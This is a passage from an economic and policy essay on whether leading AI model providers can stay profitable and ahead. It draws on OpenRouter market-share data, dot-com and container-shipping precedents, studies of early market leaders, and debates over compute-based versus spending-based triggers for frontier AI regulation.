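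Cloud computing is evidence that similar products don't have to sell at cost. But Narayanan and Kapur attribute its profit margins to the difficulty of switching providers as well as the small number of sellers. Customers store their data with a cloud company, pay fees to move it out, build on services that work only there and sign contracts that commit them to future spending. A company that only sends questions to a model has much less to move or rebuild when it changes provider. Amodei's comparison is therefore strongest if AI providers can create similar ties.

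Amodei also argued that individual models are already profitable. In his simplified example, a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion. The company loses money because it is meanwhile spending $10 billion on the next model. He expects such companies to become profitable once training budgets stop growing so fast. Patel objected that a provider can't stop training. Without a new model, it might make money for two months before customers left for a better one.

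### How buyers behave when switching is easy

One way to check how long customers stay with a model is to look at OpenRouter, an online marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models through one connection. Buyers there can switch models by changing a single line of code.

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked 358 model versions from 41 developers on the marketplace OpenRouter each week from February 2024 to October 2026. They treated each version as a separate product, since its abilities don't change after release, and combined data on its sales, price and independent test scores. Among the strongest models, the typical version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and had lost 96% within a year. New models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share,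 and the developers' own newer models took most of the rest.

| Type of work | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a leading version to lose half its share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programming | 51% | 9 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 |
| Science | 10% | 15 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 |
| Legal work | 1% | 22 |
| Translation | 1% | no decline |

Revenue held up better than share because OpenRouter grew so fast. A typical leading version still on sale after a year brought in only 8% less than it had after its launch period. But that figure excludes versions that developers had already withdrawn. The results support Patel's point that a provider must keep releasing better models, though "two months" is a little too pessimistic for most work.

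They also show that AI providers don't yet compete mainly on price, as sellers of salt or wheat do. Almost none of the market share that models lost was due to price cuts on existing models, and developers rarely changed their list prices. Customers left because a better model had appeared. Adjusted for quality, prices still fell by about 70% a year, because each new model offered more for the money. In such a market, a provider can charge well above what each model costs to run and still not earn back what it spent on research.

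Estimates of how buyers respond to price differ widely. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and took this as a sign that providers of leading models have pricing power. But expensive models are usually better, which hides much of the effect of price. When Zhang and colleagues compared models of similar ability, a 10% higher price was associated with about 7% less use. Even this estimate is probably too low, because a seller who lost only 7% of sales after a 10% price rise would earn more revenue at lower cost, and should keep raising the price.

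Many buyers on OpenRouter have also moved to cheaper models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 but only 23% in July. The closed models' volume still nearly tripled, because total use grew almost eightfold. Their share of spending is also larger than their share of tokens. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.23. At those prices, 23% of the tokens would be about 70% of spending. Some newer open-weight models, including Kimi K3, cost much more than the mid-2025 average, which would lower that figure.

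OpenRouter attracts the customers who can most easily switch providers. It doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or the millions of people who use ChatGPT directly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would choose a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI. If these users did as they said, OpenAI would lose money on the increase, but people often threaten to leave and then stay.

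Companies are also paying more attention to cost. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that businesses were starting to treat tokens as interchangeable. Ara Khazarian, chief economist of the expense-management company Ramp, called this a "crack in the AI thesis", though not a disaster.

The same AI model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared firms that host the same open-weight models and found differences in speed, reliability and the quality of the answers. Higher prices usually meant faster responses but did not reliably mean better answers. A customer who needs dependable results may therefore pay a trusted provider more than the model alone is worth.

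### Products that belong to the providers

Narayanan and Kapur accept much of what Evans says about models but expect the labs to earn their profits from products. They calculate that with a net margin of 5%, AI companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in yearly revenue to recover the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that the industry may invest by the early 2030s. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because companies subtract depreciation on their data centres before calculating net profit. Still, thin margins would leave little room for mistakes with investments that large.

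A product can keep customers in ways that a model can't, because over time it accumulates a company's documents, instructions and permissions, and employees learn to work with it. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which is meant to work more like a colleague than a tool. If such a system built up a record of how every team in a company worked, replacing it could be harder than replacing ordinary software. Some people also become attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until it brought the model back.

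Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, are the best example so far. Amodei told Patel that Claude Code began as an internal tool in early 2025. Anthropic decided to sell it because its own programmers quickly adopted it. Owning the product also helps when a model gets old, because Anthropic can move Claude Code's users to its next model. An independent application on OpenRouter can replace Claude with a rival's model overnight.

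Amodei's explanation for this success also supports Evans. Anthropic employed hundreds of programmers who could test a coding product every day, but it had none of the resources needed to start a drug company. AI providers will lack the resources they need in most industries. Much of the data they would need is in systems owned by companies such as Salesforce and SAP, and Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for. Evans also doubts that other companies will let a chatbot take over their relationship with customers. The grocery delivery company Instacart, for example, makes all its profit from advertisements, which it can't show if people order through ChatGPT.

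Investors seemed to value products and customers when Kimi K3 came out. From 15 to 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that depend mainly on their models, fell by 35% and 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have much larger businesses around them, fell by about 1%. Alphabet was an exception, falling by 6.5% although it has more products and customers to protect it than almost any other company. Taboga warns that company results, a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices on those days.

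### Whether a lead in AI research could grow

Evans assumes that rivals will keep catching up. That could change if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because the company with the best model could use it to improve its next model faster than rivals could improve theirs. Browsers and mobile networks didn't work this way. Netscape's browser, for example, did little to help its engineers write the next version.

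Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind partly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where models do well on clearly defined problems with checkable answers. He thinks AI research suits them even better, since an idea that makes training cheaper is valuable whether or not anyone understands why it works. He also cites METR, an independent group that spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the increase.

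Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted two weeks later, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would set off a long run of ever faster improvements without more chips or data. His median date for full automation is 2040. He and Patel disagree mainly about whether better AI researchers could keep making progress with fixed computing power, or would have to wait for more to run their experiments.

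Even if Patel is right about the speed, the leader's advantage may not grow. Suppose one company is three months ahead, measured at the old pace of progress. Its better AI now lets it make two months of progress every month, while its rival makes 1.8. After a year the gap has grown to 5.4 months. But if the rival also copies three months' worth of the leader's discoveries during that year, the gap falls to 2.4 months, less than at the start. Whether the lead grows depends on how fast ideas spread as well as on how good the leader's AI is.

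Patel made a similar point when he spoke to Amodei, saying that few technologies spread as fast as advances in AI research. Amodei conceded that if models could build other models, that ability might spread throughout the economy, but he thought it would then turn everything else into a commodity too. A leading AI company could slow the spread by keeping its best model for its own researchers, but it would give up the revenue from selling that model.

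Faster progress could also make a lead of the same length more valuable. If the pace of research doubles and a follower remains three months behind, its model will be twice as far behind in ability. Customers with difficult work might then pay much more for the leader's model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence on 4 December 2026 that could favour either side. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most of the recent growth in what models can do had come from better methods rather than more computing. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, which many companies could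 afford.

Kaplan's evidence weakens the idea that the cost of a final training run will leave only three or four sellers. A follower that learns the leader's methods could build a similar model fairly cheaply. But discovering those methods takes many experiments, and Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The leaders can run more experiments and keep the results secret. Their profits would therefore depend more on secrecy and less on the size of the largest training run.

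### Government control over releases

Governments could also prevent models from becoming a commodity. Evans says the Trump administration and China might prove his forecast wrong. Both had reportedly considered restricting open models, and the United States could extend its export controls.

The US government had already begun to intervene. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that these measures amounted to a licensing system, although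 the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

A licensing system can protect established companies, because they can afford lawyers and security staff and can wait out delays, while a new competitor might not be able to. A ban on foreign open-weight models would also remove some of their cheapest rivals. Some people suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI ask for regulation partly because it would protect them from competition.

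But the same system can reduce the value of a lead. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales, nearly a quarter of the time it typically takes a leading version to lose half its share on OpenRouter. If every provider waits equally long, their ranking may not change, but a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights doesn't have to wait for the US government. Governments could also limit AI prices once the service becomes essential, as they did with railroads and electricity.

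### Shipping containers

Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, compares AI to container shipping in a 2025 essay for Colossus. In 1956 Malcom McLean's company, later called SeaLand, launched the first container ship. A crane could move a sealed container from truck to ship without anyone unpacking it, which saved labour and reduced the time ships spent in port. Around 1965, once the idea looked likely to succeed, every large shipping line adopted it. They built too many ships, cut prices and then merged or formed cartels, while each new generation of ships and ports cost more.

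McLean sold SeaLand in 1969. Neumann finds only one outside investor who clearly got rich from container shipping itself, the shipowner Daniel Ludwig, who bought shares at $8.50 in 1965 and sold them at $50 in 1969. Shipbuilders did well until orders collapsed after about 1973. Much of the lasting benefit went to companies that shipped goods, such as IKEA and Walmart, and to their customers. Neumann expects consumers to receive most of the benefit of AI too, and Nordhaus's estimates for the whole economy would suggest the same.

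Neumann attributes the difference between containers and personal computers to whether established companies saw them coming. IBM ignored the personal computer for years, which gave Apple time to establish itself. McLean had no such time, because shipping lines could all see what containers would do. AI resembles containers in this respect, since every large technology company was investing in it soon after ChatGPT appeared. Neumann expects a few AI companies to survive, funded and owned by the largest technology firms. He expects these companies to take the profits of successful application makers by charging them more or copying their products. Evans's application makers might then do no better than the AI providers.

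Container shipping also shows that a commodity business can be extremely profitable during a shortage. Shipping lines made more than $200 billion in profit in 2022, after the pandemic left ports congested. Their profits fell by most of that amount the next year as space on ships became easier to find. The margins AI providers earned when computing power was scarce are similarly weak evidence of what they will earn later.

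Neumann advised readers who had not yet invested in a company that builds models not to do so. Readers who followed that advice have so far missed a large gain. Investors valued Anthropic at no more than about $350 billion in 2025, less than a sixth of its value in early December 2026. But Ludwig also made almost six times his money in four years, and he kept it because he sold before the worst of the price war.

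## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Container shipping is one precedent for AI, and the dot-com era has many more. The table lists eleven forecasts from that era, with the kind of error each forecaster made and the main reason for it.

| Forecast | What happened | Error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The browser would displace Windows, with Netscape in the lead (1995) | Microsoft won the browser market, and software moved into browsers about ten years later than expected | Firm, date | A rival with distribution bundled a free product |
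| Microsoft would collect a toll on online commerce (1995) | Shops sold to their customers without paying Microsoft | Layer | Nobody controlled the web's formats |
| Network computers would outsell PCs by 2000 (1997) | Google introduced a similar laptop in 2011 | Date | Cheap PCs undercut them |
| New websites would go on buying Sun's servers (2000) | Oracle bought Sun for about 3% of its peak value | Firm, price | Cheap machines with free software undercut it |
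| Cisco would grow fast enough to justify its share price (2000) | Cisco kept its lead, but its shares took 25 years to recover | Price | Its customers overbuilt, then stopped buying |
| Carriers would profit from soaring traffic (1998–2000) | Traffic kept growing, and several large carriers went bankrupt | Layer, date | Overbuilding |
| AOL would dominate online media (2000) | AOL lost most of its subscribers | Firm, price | The owners of broadband lines sold access themselves |
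| Portals would be the web's landlords (1998) | Google earned far more than any portal | Layer | An unexpected business model, the search auction |
| Barnes & Noble would crush Amazon (1997) | Amazon was worth more within a year | Firm | Barnes & Noble's warehouses suited shops, not homes |
| Apple would fail (1996–1997) | Apple became one of the world's most valuable companies | Firm | New products, above all the iPhone |
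| Enron would profit from online trading (2000) | Enron went bankrupt in 2001 | Firm | False accounts |

Some of the labels are debatable. The forecast about portals, for example, could count as an error about which firm would profit, because Google's page was also a place where users started.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

Cheap products beat better ones in both servers and home computers, but Oracle kept most of its existing customers even though free databases were far cheaper. Switching was harder for Oracle's customers than for Sun's, so the difficulty of switching predicted the result better than the difference in price.

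Companies that used their existing distribution against a rival succeeded less often than their reputation suggests, in only one of five attempts. Microsoft used its position on the PC to promote its browser, its online service MSN, its search engine and HailStorm, but only the browser, which is the case people remember, won. Barnes & Noble had far more customers than Amazon and also lost.

Overbuilding explains the losses at Cisco, Nortel, Lucent, Corning and the carriers. The carriers were the other companies' customers, so these losses are closer to one event than to several separate ones.

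Google's search auction, Amazon's cloud business and Apple's App Store all made money in ways that few people expected in 1997. This pattern is of little use for choosing a company, since an investor would have to foresee a business model that few others expect. Small companies that have just found a new way to charge may still be worth watching. GoTo, for example, was auctioning search results in 1998, before Google had significant revenue.

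Several cases fit none of these patterns, including AOL's dependence on other companies' lines and the frauds at Enron, CUC and WorldCom. Overbuilding explains Cisco's lost sales in 2001, but its shares took until 2025 to recover because their price in March 2000 was so high.

With so many mechanisms to choose from, a writer can explain almost any outcome afterwards. In 1997 Netscape and Amazon were both young and famous, and both faced a much larger rival that could match or undercut their prices. Nobody could have predicted from the four patterns alone that Netscape would lose and Amazon would win. They would also have needed specific knowledge, such as how a bookshop's warehouse works.

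### Forecasts that nobody retells

Writers return to Netscape and Sun because their decline surprised people. A correct forecast that a leading company would stay ahead makes a dull story. Suppose forecasters make 100 confident predictions about leading companies and 70 come true. If people later retell half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will tell 15 stories of failure and 7 of success. Someone who knew only those stories would think that about two thirds of the predictions had failed, when only 30% had.

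Most people whom strategy+business informally surveyed guessed that about 90% of dot-com companies had failed, but its own figures suggest that about half did. For instance, 55% of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses were still active two years after the Nasdaq reached its low in September 2002.

Many early leaders lasted. Microsoft and Intel supplied the operating system and the processor for IBM's first PC in 1981, and more than forty years later most PCs still ran Windows on Intel chips. Amazon was one of the first large online shops and the first company to rent out servers on a large scale. In 2025 it was still the largest American online retailer and the largest seller of rented computing power. The table includes Amazon only because sceptics expected it to fail, and a table of forecasts by early supporters such as Meeker would show correct predictions.

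Even so, these companies were not always good investments. Microsoft's shares did not pass their 1999 record until 2016, and Intel was worth less than half as much at the end of 2025 as in March 2000.

Lists that forecasters published in advance are a fairer test than famous stories. Nine of Fortune's ten stocks lost money over the decade, but only two of the companies went bankrupt. All nine companies in Siegel's article lost value, but only Nortel went bankrupt. Price errors were much more common than firm errors in these lists, while the table of famous cases has six firm errors and three price errors. But Fortune and Siegel both chose their companies in 2000, when it was unusually easy to pay too much, and Fortune's list has become famous largely because it did so badly.

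Book and Frontani, in *Forecasting the Internet*, catalogued a broader set of 244 predictions published in newspapers, magazines and a popular book between 1993 and 1995. Most of the themes they identified concern the internet's effects on society, so the collection can't show how often people picked the right company. They also mention an experiment in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts to anticipate whether a technology would succeed.

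### How often early leaders last

A base rate, the share of similar cases that turned out a certain way, can correct for the influence of memorable stories. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) measured how often the first company to sell a new kind of product keeps its market. Earlier researchers had found a large advantage for these pioneers. In PIMS, the database most of them used, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and almost half led their markets.

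PIMS had two serious flaws. It left out companies that had failed, and it relied on one person at each surviving company to say whether that company had been "one of the pioneers". More than half said yes, including several competitors in some markets.

Golder and Tellis instead looked for accounts from the time when each market was forming, and took usable information from 450 articles and 125 books. Such accounts can be very different from what people remember. In the 1960s, a financial magazine praised Howard Johnson's, the world's largest chain of highway restaurants, as a pioneer of franchising and a fabulous success. From that description, a modern reader would probably guess McDonald's. A company called MITS was selling a personal computer in 1975, before Apple existed, though many people credit Apple with the first one.

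The study examined 36 product categories in detail, from cameras to video games. It counted a pioneer as a failure if its brand had disappeared from the category. It also identified each category's early leader, the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |
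| Still led, categories begun since the Second World War | 6% | 44% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in the post-war categories. Golder and Tellis suspected that earlier researchers had often mistaken these companies for pioneers. Excluding pioneers that failed also raised the pioneers' average market share, which was 19% among the survivors.

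OpenAI, Anthropic and Google resemble the early leaders more than the pioneers, because they are ahead while sales are growing fast. If the comparison is right, the base rate implies much better odds for them than the famous dot-com stories do. But each market has only one early leader, so the base rate can apply to at most one of the three in any market. OpenAI leads in consumer chatbots by number of users, while Anthropic has more revenue. A forecaster has to define the market before using the base rate, and the definition can determine which company counts as the early leader.

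The figure is also imprecise. With only 36 categories, the true share of early leaders that keep their position could plausibly be between about 37% and 69%. It depends on the date of the study too. Golder and Tellis listed IBM as the current leader in personal computers and Kodak in cameras, but IBM sold its PC business in 2005 and Kodak went bankrupt in 2012. They chose only well-established categories, so the figure leaves out early leaders in products that never caught on, such as the network computer. They also measured market share rather than profit.

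AI models also improve faster than most of these products did. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later study of 36 categories, found that pioneers failed more often where newcomers gained more from newer technology, and did worse where buyers cared more about quality. Both conditions apply to AI. But this result is about pioneers, and technological change may threaten early leaders less. In Golder and Tellis's sample, early leaders in durable goods such as televisions, where technology changes more, kept their position at least as often as early leaders in goods such as soap and soft drinks.

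### How often dot-com start-ups survived

Most companies in a new industry never lead it, and their record differs from the leaders'. In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (working paper 2006, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2007), Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller examined business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to one venture capital fund, which avoided choosing companies by their later success. The sample included 788 internet companies that had launched a website and offered something for sale.

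By 2004, 48% of these dot-coms were still operating, counting 57 that other companies had bought. An average of about 14% closed each year, similar to the rate among American car makers in the 1900s and television makers in the early 1950s. Tyre makers closed at a lower rate until 1921, when 30% of them left the industry in one year. The dot-coms therefore failed at a fairly normal rate for a new industry, although the fall in their share prices was unusual.

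Companies with more money from private investors were no more likely to survive. Of the 138 that had raised at least $3 million, exactly half had closed. Goldfarb and colleagues blame a strategy called "Get Big Fast", in which a start-up spent heavily to win its market before anyone else could. They argue that investors copied one another because they could see what others were funding but not yet whether it worked. In their account, this put too much money into too few companies and may have discouraged other companies from entering markets that someone already seemed to have won. They acknowledge that the high survival rate is their only direct evidence that too few companies entered.

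The two studies seem to disagree about spending, but they looked at different sets of companies. Golder and Tellis, who think early leaders succeeded partly because they committed large resources to building their markets, studied companies that had already become leaders. The sample used by Goldfarb and colleagues also included companies that raised a lot of money and then closed. Heavy spending by AI providers is therefore weak evidence that they will last.

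Money could still be important in AI, because developing a leading model requires expensive experiments and training, whereas a dot-com company could launch a website cheaply. Only about 1% of the start-ups in the sample had raised more than $69 million, so the study provides little evidence about companies that raise tens of billions.

The estimated chance that at least one of the three leading AI providers will fail depends heavily on the base rate. It would be about 22% if each had the early leaders' 8% chance of failure, and about 89% if each had the dot-com start-ups' 52%. Both estimates treat the three as independent, although a fall in AI investment would hurt them all. The rates also cover different periods: a few years for the start-ups and decades for the early leaders. Neither rate suits Google, which could abandon its AI models and still have a large business.

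### What a single boom can show

The eleven cases all come from one boom, so they provide much less evidence than eleven independent cases would. The same investors funded many of the companies, and the same crash cut off their funding. Lower interest rates in 2000, or home broadband three years earlier, might have changed several of the outcomes in the table at once.

The history can still show that more outcomes are possible than people expect, including better ones. In 1997 Amazon's supporters argued that it could be worth more than a bookseller, but none of them described a company worth over $2 trillion.

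The analogy can't be used to predict the next winner, because the successors in these cases had little in common beforehand. Excite lost to Google, which began as a university research project, and Netscape lost to Microsoft, the largest software company in the world. Sun lost customers to Intel's chips combined with Linux, which volunteers had helped to write. Nokia lost its lead in phones after Apple, a computer maker that had nearly failed, entered the market.

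Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will still make the three best models in 2036, then lowers this to 50% because of the dot-com record. She has 20 more percentage points to assign to other outcomes. The record doesn't justify assigning them all to open-weight models, to Apple, or to a company that doesn't exist yet. To do that, she needs evidence about AI, such as how quickly rivals copy new methods and whether customers can leave.

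People who argue from one case tend to choose the case that suits them. Gruber compared OpenAI with Netscape, but an enthusiast could just as easily compare it with Google in 2004, which also looked expensive. Both comparisons have some merit, so the choice between them has to be based on something other than the history.

### The companies that signed in Seoul

Governments also have to guess which AI companies will matter, but they can be less precise than investors. A regulator only needs to make sure that its rules cover the companies whose models could do serious harm, which it can do without ranking the leaders or valuing their shares.

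In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). "Frontier" means the most capable models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks. The table compares the original signatories with the leading developers of late 2026.

| Position in late 2026 | Signed in May 2024 | Did not sign in May 2024 |
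|---|---|---|
| Made the three highest-scoring models of November | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Made some of the best open-weight models | Amazon, Zhipu AI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |
| Other original signatories | Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI | |

The list was right in the most important respect, because it included all three of the current leaders. This was partly because it was long. Of the 16 signatories, 13 did not make one of the top three models, and Inflection had lost most of its staff two months before it signed. The British government had added more organisations by February 2025. Because the list is voluntary, including companies that turn out not to matter does the public very little harm.

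The omission of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI matters more. Both already existed, but neither was well known outside China. Their models are open-weight, so if the leading American companies promised to hold back a dangerous ability and DeepSeek or Moonshot then published a model that had it, the promise would delay the ability's spread by only a few months.

So far, though, the weakness of the promises has been a bigger problem than having the wrong names. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that in the past two years the top three developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. ARI campaigns for binding regulation, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary promises fail. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares the Seoul commitments with several later laws and codes. The commitments, laws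 and codes mostly agree on what developers should do, such as assessing and reducing risks, but differ on what the rules should cover.

### Rules for firms and rules for models

A binding rule that names particular companies can go out of date quickly. In January 2001 the American communications regulator barred AOL Time Warner from offering video messaging over its cable lines until it opened its instant messenger to rivals. The regulator lifted the condition in August 2003, after AOL's share of messaging fell.

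*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests regulating any company that spends above a certain threshold, such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development, without naming specific companies. A newcomer would fall under the rules as soon as it spent that much, and a former leader would drop out if it cut its spending below the threshold. The approach therefore allows for mistakes about which companies will succeed, like those investors made in the 1990s.

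The usual alternative is a trigger based on a property of the model, most often the amount of computing used to train it. This was attractive while bigger training runs were the main source of progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could see who was buying scarce chips and energy, and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

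Ball and Ramakrishnan think this trigger failed almost at once. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improved its answers by working on them for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and its training had almost certainly used too little computing for the bill to cover it. The amount of computing is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count computing used for failed training runs, for producing artificial training data, and for learning that continues after release. Companies could then arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

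New evidence supports this criticism. Anthropic said it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training. A rule based only on each model's training compute would have missed some of the models that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

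Other measures of a model have gaps too. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on "loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the discussion but noted that loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A lab could therefore make its models considerably more capable without approaching the limit.

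Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the system that monitors for misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would have to update a spending threshold less often. The record since 2023 supports them, because the leading models have changed order repeatedly but still come from nearly the same group of companies.

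The 1990s are less encouraging. A spending threshold in 1999 would have covered Excite@Home long before Google, which lost only $6.5 million that year. Google would have crossed the threshold during the several more years it took to become powerful, but a small AI company might not give regulators as much warning. Renting the computing power for 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so a company could pay for seven such training runs a year and stay just under $1 billion. Salaries and experiments would use up much of that budget, but a company that copied the leaders' methods would need fewer experiments. Falling training costs thus weaken both kinds of trigger.

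Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They worry less that a large developer would split into smaller companies to stay under the threshold, because courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier companies that the trick would be obvious.

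A law can also combine the two triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention rules that would cover everything a developer does once it has trained a single model above the computing threshold. A law could also apply to any company that met either the spending test or the computing test, which would cover more of the possible newcomers but also burden some harmless ones. If it required a company to meet both tests, a newcomer with an efficient method could avoid the law by failing either one.

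AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, as enacted in 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. An efficient newcomer with little revenue could therefore avoid the strictest duties even if it made one of the best models.

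Congress is considering both approaches. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would set duties based on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would instead require approval for each advanced model before its release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). This requirement could catch a dangerous model from an unexpected company, unless the law defines "advanced" by a measure that the company can stay below.
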